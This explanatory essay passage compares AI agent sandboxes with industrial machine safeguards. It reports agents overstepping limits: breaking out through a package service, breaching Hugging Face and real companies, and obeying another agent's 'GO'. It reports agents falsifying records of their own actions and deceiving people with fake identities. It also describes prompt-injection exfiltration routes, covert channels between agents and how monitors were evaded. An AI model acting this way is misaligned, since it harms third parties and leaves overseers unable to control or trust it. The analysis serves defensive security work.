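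Some systems cannot perform the check. Stouffer and his co-authors warn that certain industrial controllers don't support the technology zero trust needs, that plant workers may share credentials, and that the extra checks could delay a response. They suggest using zero trust mainly at the higher levels of the network. CoSAI recommends refusing the action whenever a system cannot apply the narrower authority, which is safer but prevents the agent from using a lot of older equipment.

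A boundary at the resource also can't fully replace one around the agent, because the resource may lack information that is available only on the agent's side. After files left Cowork through a permitted address, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's token. It put the check there because only the virtual machine could identify where a request came from, and Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. The gym's server, by contrast, had a record of who owned the booking.

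### The pump itself

At the pump, the hazard zone is physical again. Engineers know how fast the motor can turn and how much pressure the pipes can take. A separate safety controller can stop the motor when the pressure exceeds a set limit, whoever or whatever sent the command. Engineers can estimate a meaningful failure rate per hour for this controller, which they can't do for a sandbox.

The agent must not be able to change that limit. Stouffer and his co-authors advise plants to leave the physical keys on controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them. Where the key blocks changes, an agent can't make them even if it has every password in the plant, because it can't turn the key. The drawbacks are that a technician has to visit the machine for each update and that a false alarm can stop production.

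*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places most large language models well away from this equipment, at the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models typically work closer to the machines. CISA also warns that attackers could manipulate AI systems to bypass safety measures, which is a good reason to keep the safety controller independent of any model.

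A safety controller prevents an explosion but still lets the agent run the plant badly in many ways. If the agent sets the pump slightly too slow, the plant might underfill bottles for a week without coming near a pressure limit. The controller also has no influence over payments or records.

For this job, the plant could send sensor data to the agent through a one-way link, give it a supplier account with a low limit, and route its payments through a gateway. A technician would set the pump speed by hand. If the vibration got worse at three in the morning, the agent could report it but could not slow the pump, so the plant might lose a pump that a less restricted agent would have saved.

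## What gets through the boundary of a sandbox?

The boundaries around the bottling plant's agent have deliberate openings, because without them the agent would be no use to the plant. Sensor data comes in, orders and payments go out, and a technician carries advice to the pump. Computer scientists began studying what can leak through such openings about fifty years before companies started putting AI agents in sandboxes.

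### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who wants to run someone else's program on private data. A program that calculates taxes, for instance, has to read the customer's income, which the program's owner might also like to know. Lampson called a program confined if it could not pass information to anyone except the customer who had called it. Confinement is hard to achieve because a program has many ways to leave information where somebody else can find it. Lampson sorted these into three kinds.

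- A legitimate channel is one that the program is supposed to use. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner needs a copy, so the program can hide a few digits of the customer's income in the amount it charges.
- A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, at once or later, such as a temporary file.
- A covert channel is a mechanism that nobody meant for communication. The program can keep the processor busy for one second and idle for the next, and another program on the same computer can read the pattern from changes in its own speed.

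Lampson also gave rules for confinement. The strictest forbids the confined program from calling any other program. If it must call others, each must be either trustworthy or confined as well. An operator can break this second rule without noticing, because a helper program that looks harmless may have its own connections.

Lampson's customer worried about information getting out. An agent's operator also has to worry about the text that comes in, because reading it can change what the agent does next.

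### An approved address

The best documented leak through a legitimate channel happened in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its allowlist. Any Anthropic customer can also store files through that address.

Anthropic learned from an outside report how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

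The user's credentials stayed safe in the host's keychain, which prevents an attacker from stealing a key, but this attacker had supplied a key instead. The agent did not need to reach a forbidden address or break out of the virtual machine. According to Anthropic, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the data left by a permitted path.

An allowlist entry is broad because an address identifies only where a request is going, not the function it calls or the account it uses. Suppose a service offers 40 functions at one address and an agent needs two of them. A filter that checks only the address permits all 40, with any account whose key the agent has. If the service adds another function, the filter permits that too, without any change to the list.

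Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks for the session's token as well as the destination, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key even when the destination is correct. The proxy also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere, which could turn the server into a relay.

This fix closes the route through one address, owned by the agent's developer. A company that adds a file-sharing site to its allowlist has the same problem, and the site may have no way to issue a token for each session. The new proxy also runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent that took over the whole machine could presumably interfere with it.

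A flaw in ChatGPT had a similar cause. Willison (2026) summarises a report by Parameter Labs, which found a way to take over users' accounts through a shared link. ChatGPT's web page accepted scripts only from a few approved sites, including YouTube, but a function on YouTube could return text written by an attacker, which the page would then run as a script. When OpenAI approved YouTube, it also approved this function, which it probably never considered. The barrier was in the user's browser, and no agent tried to get past it.

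### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's research sandboxes had a storage channel. They got their software from a package service called Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory had to accept requests from the sandboxes and connect to the internet to download packages. Because it was not confined, it had to be trustworthy under Lampson's second rule.

Agents began leaving notes for each other across sandboxes during training in May 2026, two months before the breach of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an agent needed a protein database file that it had no way to obtain. It guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential, and the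 service let anyone with that credential write files, so the agents could leave notes without exploiting a software flaw.

By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that made the service send requests to the internet for them. They relied partly on information from the message board. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the messages before the people in charge of the response understood the board's significance.

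The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new message board, this time writing their messages in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. The service did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see which packages others had fetched even before they began to communicate. Removing the ability to write files had not closed the storage channel, because an ordinary package request also left something that others could read.

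On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The boundary failed at the package service, which the sandboxes were allowed to contact. The agent exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet.

According to METR's figures, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, all supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 took part in the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and combined them with unknown flaws in the company's systems. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private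 code repositories.

Most of the 1,200 probably could not have got that far alone. If 20,000 agents are isolated from each other and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, about two will get out on average. There is an 86% chance that at least one finds a way out, and if the agents can leave each other notes, every agent that reads its note can then use it. An isolation failure between agents therefore also weakens the boundary around all of them.

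The agents were trying to pass a test that required them to break into software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the data without breaking into anything. But they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had got it, and according to METR they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

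Messages on the board could also change what an agent did. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and refused to take part.

The package service also kept what earlier agents had left in it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and working code from the earlier intrusion in a part of the service readable from the sandboxes, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI later removed the service from this research environment.

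OpenAI ran the test under unusual conditions. It had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100, so an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. But the shared credential and the unseparated cache were ordinary engineering choices, and other firms that run many agents have the same reasons to make them.

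### Sandboxes left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that six of the 141,006 runs involved the break-ins at three organisations mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the tests, knew the machines were online.

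The route to the internet was already open, so these agents did not have to escape. In August, Anthropic scanned a set of test runs that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The table lists all four.

| Model | Runs | What it broke into | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Systems of third parties | Broke in after it had failed to abort its task |
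| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company whose domain matched the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A security firm, through a malicious package | Noticed the signs but argued itself back into the simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | A company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

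Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, extracting credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Weak passwords and pages without a login were enough to break in, so none of the models needed a previously unknown flaw.

The instructions made matters worse by falsely telling the models they had no internet access. A model told this can mistake a real website for part of the exercise, since cybersecurity exercises do include realistic fake ones. In July, Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation.

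Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that defence. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model, which had looked the best of the group, kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from the models' own statements.

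The original error was in the network settings, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. An electrician who is told that a circuit is dead still tests it before touching the wires. Anthropic and Irregular had no equivalent step. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before a test is one of the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

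Other developers have had similar trouble. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the public internet during tests by Irregular that were meant to be isolated. It reports further incidents in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where agents were intentionally given internet access so they could look for their own tools, as a real attacker would. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that Google got its model Gemini to attack some websites, though he calls the attacks gentle.

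A misconfigured sandbox doesn't fit any of Lampson's three kinds of channel, because he asked what could leak from a system that enforced its rules. In these tests, the rule was only a sentence in the model's instructions.

### Channels nobody meant to build

The folder names at OpenAI were a storage channel in Lampson's scheme, since one agent wrote them and another read them. Many people today would also call them a covert channel, because nobody had intended them to carry messages. Lampson used that term for effects that every running program has, such as the load it puts on a shared processor, and these are harder to close.

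An operator can block such a channel by making the program's use of the machine follow a fixed pattern, whatever the program is doing. This wastes computing time, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry instead. This limit protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes and the word "GO" would take 16 seconds.

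Business Standard's report on the October 2026 tests of OpenAI's rebuilt sandboxes describes agents on isolated machines passing messages through hardware timing.

A covert channel works only if sender and receiver both look for it and use the same code. In Lampson's example, the program's owner could arrange this in advance. Copies of one model can't agree on a code beforehand, but they may arrive at the same one because they reason alike. They may also have learnt in training to look for such channels. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that some agents had left messages for each other in web addresses listed on a shared page, although they lacked the tool that OpenAI provides for teamwork. OpenAI thinks they had generalised from other training in which working together through that tool had helped. The more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, became more common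 as training went on.

None of the break-ins at Hugging Face or at Anthropic's four sets of victims needed a timing channel, because the agents had easier routes. An operator with limited time will probably prevent more harm by separating shared caches and checking which account a request uses than by hiding the load on a processor. But when the secret is a short key and many agents share the same hardware, giving each agent a separate machine is more reliable.

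### Pallets and text

A robot cell also has openings that things pass through all day. A pallet can be the wrong size or arrive at the wrong time, and a person may slip in beside it while the light curtain is muted. But a pallet of car doors doesn't influence what the robot decides to do. If a car door is faulty, the robot makes a bad weld or jams.

Some production lines come closer to a sandbox because the robot chooses its program by reading a barcode on the part. But the barcode can only select from the programs that engineers have loaded, so a wrong code starts the wrong program and an unknown code stops the line.

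An agent has no such fixed list. It reads web pages, emails and code comments, any of which may contain instructions written in ordinary language, like its user's requests. Checks for malicious code don't catch these instructions, just as with software packages.

Developers can make an agent's input more like a barcode by having a second agent read the untrusted material and pass on only structured facts, an arrangement that Anthropic describes. For an invoice, these might be the supplier, the amount and the date. An instruction can't get through a field that accepts only a number, but it might get through the supplier's name if that field accepts any text. Anthropic also warns that if the main agent trusts the second agent's summary more than it would trust the invoice itself, it is more likely to follow an instruction that reaches it through the summary.

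This method also sacrifices much of what agents are for. An assistant that answers letters or reviews contracts has to read the actual words.

Willison quotes Green as saying that, in the OpenAI incident, agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if the cache were replaced with email, Slack messages or shared documents, and the isolated test agents with personal agents working for different people, the result would have everything needed for a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Here the worm would be text that takes over an agent and gets it to send the same text to other agents.

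OpenAI's agents had to improvise their channel, and OpenAI could remove the package service once it understood the problem. An email assistant is designed with such a channel, so its owner can't remove the channel without giving up the assistant.

An Anthropic researcher wrote a prompt that tricked Claude Code into sending out a colleague's cloud credentials. Staff then posted the prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

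Whether such a text would spread depends on how many agents each hijacked agent can reach and how often those agents follow its instructions. If each hijacked agent reaches 50 others, the worm grows only if more than 2% of them follow the instructions and pass them on. Anthropic reports a 0.1% success rate for a single prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7, and at that rate the worm would die out almost at once. The reported rate rises to 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which would be enough for the worm to grow. A real worm may get only one attempt at each agent, but its author could test it beforehand on the same model that thousands of people use, and a text that works on one copy will often work on the others.

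There are reasons to doubt that the OpenAI incident would recur among office assistants. Its agents had closely related tasks and a common interest in fooling the scorer, and even then some refused to join in. Personal agents work for people with different aims and run with more safeguards. According to Green, OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, but he knows of no case outside a test. His argument shows that the channel exists in ordinary use, but it can't show how fast anything would spread through it.

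### Cases that nobody reports

Almost all of this evidence comes from barriers that failed. Runs in which the agent stayed inside are seldom reported, so outsiders can't work out how often sandboxes hold. Anthropic's searches are an exception. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for a closer look. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A rate of four in 481 million could be misleadingly low, though, because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and in many the agent may have had no opportunity or reason to leave.

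Developers can also miss failures. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search because it did not know those test runs had internet access. In September 2026, outside researchers found 18,000 messages on a public German wiki from agents that called themselves OpenAI's, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Over six weeks, the agents had used 3,700 names and swapped test answers and ideas for getting around their sandboxes. An agent's own statement about who made it is weak evidence, though the researchers thought internal testing was the likely source.

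The best independent account of the Hugging Face breach has limits. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days in all. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which left out the training runs in May where the first board appeared. The transcripts, about 1,300 of them, were far too long to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders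 can't judge how far these encouraged the attack.

Blocked attempts are even harder to find in the record. OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet on 9 July, but this became public only because the agent then got out through the package service.

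## Do people strengthen the barrier or open it?

Nearly every barrier depends partly on people. A worker closes the gate of a robot cell after clearing a jam, and a developer decides whether a coding agent may run a command outside its sandbox. Long-running factory records show that many workers open the barrier, usually because it is in the way of their work.

### Why workers defeat guards

Defeating a safeguard means deliberately disabling it, for example by removing a fence panel or bypassing an interlock so that the machine runs with its gate open. Accident investigators in Germany kept finding such cases, but Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) explain in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* that nobody had a reliable estimate of how common they were or knew clearly why people did it. The German accident insurers therefore ran two surveys. One asked roughly 1,000 safety experts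 for general estimates, and the other examined about 200 machines with defeated safeguards.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006), by team members Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, reports the results for metalworking firms. In 940 returned questionnaires, the experts estimated on average that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. The insurers' press release, which DGUV still publishes, applies the total of 37% to "all stationary industrial machines". The survey doesn't support such a broad claim, because it covered one industry and asked about devices, and a machine can have several.

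The detailed survey helps explain why people defeat safeguards. Inspectors filled in a form for each of 202 defeated safeguards and asked the operators for their views. Some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a safeguard. A worker setting up a tool often needs to watch it move from close by, but the guard blocks the view or stops the machine. Operators also rated the danger from defeated safeguards much lower than the inspectors did.

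A newer survey suggests that the problem has persisted. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, collected between 2020 and 2022. On average they estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17.2%. Permanent defeat is especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know that the safeguard no longer works.

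It is hard to tell whether people defeat safeguards less often than in 2006. The new total is lower, but it covers all industries. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier sample, the estimate is 39.6% of machines. Since that figure includes any machine with even one defeated safeguard, it could exceed the old 37% without any change in behaviour. More than half of the respondents believe the practice has declined over ten years, and fewer than a fifth believe it has grown. All of these numbers are impressions, and individual estimates varied widely.

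The survey is more informative about which safeguards people defeat. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as gates with interlocks. The figure was 32% for fixed fences and 15% for protective devices such as light curtains. DGUV says the last figure is low because protective devices get in the way less. Respondents most often named fault clearing as the occasion for defeating safeguards (63%), followed by setting up and repair (each just over half).

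Half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated, and only 17% could rule this out. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere, and they were twice as likely to report an accident caused by it. Part of this link may arise because someone who sees many defeated safeguards has more chances to see a manager ignore one. A fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine, and a few said that machines had arrived with the means to defeat them.

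EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards. It links this figure to the same survey, so the figure is probably a rough estimate rather than a count.

People can also undermine a safeguard without touching it. In DGUV's experiment with a virtual robot, cautious participants kept further away from the invisible detection zone than they needed to. Others looked for the quickest route and accepted sometimes entering the zone, as long as this delayed them only a little. Participants entered a box-shaped zone significantly more often than a spherical one, partly because the box's corners stuck out into the space where people naturally walked.

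### Injuries inside the fence

Workers most often defeat safeguards to clear faults, and fault clearing also appears repeatedly in records of robot deaths. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the worker.

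Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions. Of the 17 that specify the work, 12 involve freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A fence does little to protect people doing these jobs, because they work inside it.

The census doesn't record how many hours people spent on each kind of work, so it doesn't show the risk per hour. But if maintenance made up, say, a tenth of the hours people spent near robots, and the other 17 deaths all happened during other work, an hour of maintenance would have been about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work.

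Maintenance was involved in 8 of 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of 22 after that. Part of the increase may come from better records, since the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011. The number of deaths stayed fairly level over the whole period, although annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the 1984 death of a machine operator with 15 years' experience, whom many considered one of the best at working with the plant's two robots. The rear of a robot pinned the operator against a safety pole. According to Layne, the operator had entered the cell without shutting off the power or locking the switch. Familiarity may make such a shortcut more tempting, because a skilled operator has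 probably entered the cell many times without harm.

Nonfatal injuries follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 robot accidents that happened in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43%, and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened during operation, but typically when normal work was interrupted, such as when a worker removed a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

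Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous area, and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. They trace much of the behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. These categories depend on judgement, because an investigator could blame either the worker who reached into a running machine or the designer who provided no safe way to clear it.

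A fence also does not prevent injuries that have little to do with the robot's movement. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), reviewers read the descriptions of 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting parts. The robot had power in 522 cases and no power in 202, and the other descriptions were unclear. At least 150 claims involved a robot in a cage and 336 a robot without one, but more than half of the descriptions were unclear about this too, so these counts cannot be used to measure how much safer a cage is.

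The most serious cases often involve a hand rather than a whole person. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 accidents from the severe injury reports that OSHA collected from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The paper calls for guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. Even a good sensor would not protect a technician who has switched it off to find a fault.

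### Approving an agent's actions

A permission prompt resembles a gate with an interlock. The agent stops, the user reads the proposed action, and nothing happens until the user agrees. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a user approves 930. The table shows three such users.

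| How the user decides | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and understands it | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | about 69 | about 1 | about 9 |
| Refuses only what looks unfamiliar, and the harmful requests look familiar | 70 | 0 | 10 |

Anthropic's 93% figure doesn't show whether prompts protect anything, because it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that users refuse. Anthropic is also concerned about approval fatigue, its term for users paying less attention as prompts pile up. It acknowledges that a feature meant to provide oversight could weaken it.

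Time is part of the explanation. If a developer gets 200 prompts a day and reads each for 30 seconds, the reading takes an hour and 40 minutes. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would leave this developer with 32 prompts and 16 minutes of reading. A person can plausibly give that many requests some thought. Machine safety experts recommend the same remedy for defeated guards, which is to design the machine so that people have less reason to bypass them.

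In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt it more often while it works. They save time by watching for signs that the agent is going off track instead of checking each step. This is reasonable if they notice the signs in time. Anthropic doubts that the approach will keep working, because agents write increasingly complicated commands and one person may supervise several agents at once. Even an attentive user can't take back a file that has already left the computer.

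Anthropic has since handed many approvals to software. Its "auto mode" lets safer actions through without asking the user and stops about 83% of overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, before it takes effect. If all 10 harmful requests in the example were of that kind, about 8 would be stopped and 2 would get through. Software doesn't get tired, which is an advantage over the second and third users in the table. Without a matching figure for people, it is unclear whether auto mode does better than an attentive developer.

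A worker who defeats a guard risks their own fingers, which gives them some reason to be careful. A developer who approves a bad command may lose nothing, because the files, money or customer records can belong to someone else. The German surveys suggest that personal danger is a weak deterrent even for machine operators, since they underestimated it. A firm has less reason still to assume that a developer who faces no such danger will be cautious.

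### When the user delivers the attack

Approval fatigue happens when people who could have spotted a problem don't look. But checking the user's request would not have helped in the exercise where an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The researcher sent an email along the lines of "can you run this for me?" with the prompt ready to paste. One of the prompt's setup steps was to send out the colleague's cloud credentials, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs.

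Many defences against prompt injection compare what an agent is doing with what its user asked for. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the agent to send out a password, this check can detect that sending the password wasn't part of the request. In the exercise, the employee pasted in the whole prompt, so the instruction to send the credentials was part of the user's request, and the check would find no mismatch.

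The employee wanted to help a colleague and did not intend to give away any credentials, but the software had only the text to go on. Even a model that was better at inferring intentions from the same text would still have to decide whether the user meant the instruction they typed.

Software could treat any attempt to send credentials to an unfamiliar address as suspicious, whoever asks for it. Such a rule might well have stopped the theft, but because it ignores the user's intent, it would also hinder a developer with a good reason to move credentials between systems. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment remain effective in this situation. If the sandbox cannot read the credentials file, or the network blocks the outside address, the prompt fails no matter who typed it.

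A confirmation prompt might also have helped if it had made clear that the agent was about to send cloud credentials to a stranger's server. But it would have depended on the same employee, who trusted the sender and may have been used to approving requests. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done what Claude did, but nobody tested this. The claim seems too strong, because some contractors would ask why a setup routine needs to send out a password file.

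The result of 24 out of 25 measures how reliably one prompt worked on the agent. The exercise tricked one employee, so it doesn't show how often such emails succeed. An attacker has to trick the employee and then get the agent to follow the prompt. The first step was a confidence trick that companies have struggled with for decades. With an agent, the victim no longer has to hand over a password. Once they paste some text, the agent finds the password and sends it.

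### Agents that turn to people outside

In the phishing exercise, a person used the agent's user to reach the agent. An agent can also use people to reach something it cannot access itself. A human intermediary is a person who carries out or permits an action for an agent, knowingly or not.

An early example appears in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its model GPT-4, which describes a safety test involving TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. With some help from researchers, the model asked a worker there to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether they were dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution. This barrier tested whether a human was present, so hiring one was enough to pass it. The worker also couldn't have known what the puzzle was protecting.

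More recent agents have tried to deceive people while pursuing a larger goal. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, CNN) reports that Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. In one case, an agent used its false identities to press a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program, but the maintainer refused.

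The institute was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI with lowered safeguards, so one run in twelve is not an estimate of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do this. The case shows that an agent can come up with this approach and partly carry it out against a real person. It also shows a limit of network rules, because a maintainer's job includes reading messages from strangers, and a filter that permits normal use of a code-hosting site will usually let such a message through.

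In October 2026, agents also contacted staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Such contact does no damage by itself. But when an agent can write to people, the effects it can have depend partly on what those people are willing to do, which engineers can't determine from a network diagram.

The strength of the barrier therefore depends partly on how persuasive an agent can be. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems outperformed debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because people had to give something up.

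The donation study is less direct evidence about gatekeepers, because donors break no rule by giving and nobody has told them to refuse. A gatekeeper usually has a rule to follow, can ask a colleague and can end the conversation. The study also compares one persuader with another and doesn't measure how often a person told to refuse would give in. If a skilled human could persuade one gatekeeper in 100, and the ratio from the donations also applied to gatekeepers, an AI system could persuade about three. Any single gatekeeper would still be unlikely to agree, but an agent that could write to 1,000 of them would find about 30 who did.

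In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to study gatekeepers directly. He twice played an AI locked in a computer, and each time a volunteer who was confident of keeping it there played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours, and both volunteers eventually agreed to let the AI out. By his own account, Yudkowsky later played three more rounds for larger sums of money and won only one.

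These games are weak evidence. There were only five, a human played the AI, and letting it out had no real consequences. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge which arguments worked or whether they would work on other people. The rules required the gatekeeper to keep talking, but a real one could refuse. At most, the games show that a person's confidence beforehand is a poor guide to how well they will resist. The tests with real software projects and real donations are more informative, although they are less like the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

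### The robot never asks

Workers prop open gates for their own reasons, such as a jam, a deadline or a poor view of the tool. The robot has no part in the decision. It doesn't offer the worker a faster way to finish the shift, pretend to be the supervisor or try the next worker when the first one refuses. An engineer can therefore solve most of the problem by removing the reason for opening the gate, for example by adding a safe slow mode for setup.

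The same approach helps with agents. Fewer prompts and better tools reduce users' own reasons for approving requests without checking them, but don't address reasons that come from the agent or from an attacker using the agent to send messages. An agent can falsely tell a user that a deadline is close or that a colleague has already approved the request, and it can tailor the story to that user. In OpenAI's research sandboxes, one agent's "GO" and a short deadline were enough to make another agent act without permission, and people respond to deadlines too.

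Many workplaces would create the pressure without any deception. Lee and colleagues found that haste and tight deadlines contributed to many of the Korean accidents, and in the German survey managers often tolerated what workers did to keep production going. A software firm that praises developers for how much their agents produce gives them a similar reason to click "approve".

### A person as the barrier

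People sometimes strengthen a barrier. In the institute's tests, a person stopped an agent that faced no technical obstacle. Robot maintenance has a well-tried method for making a person part of the barrier. For work inside a robot cell, Layne recommends complete power shutdown and lockout, in which the worker switches off the power, fixes a personal padlock to the switch and keeps the key. Nobody outside can restart the robot by mistake, even under urgent orders, because the worker it could hurt has the only key.

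A lockout requires one decision at the start, after which the lock holds even if the worker is tired or distracted. It also gives control to the person most at risk. Permission prompts instead require a new decision every few minutes, from someone who may not bear the consequences.

The maintainer's position was closer to that of the worker with the padlock. Nothing enters a software project until a maintainer accepts it, so ignoring a message keeps the barrier closed. A maintainer can also judge the proposed code by reading it, without working out who sent it, which makes a false identity less useful. A maintainer loses little by refusing a stranger, because the delay falls on the person who wanted the change.

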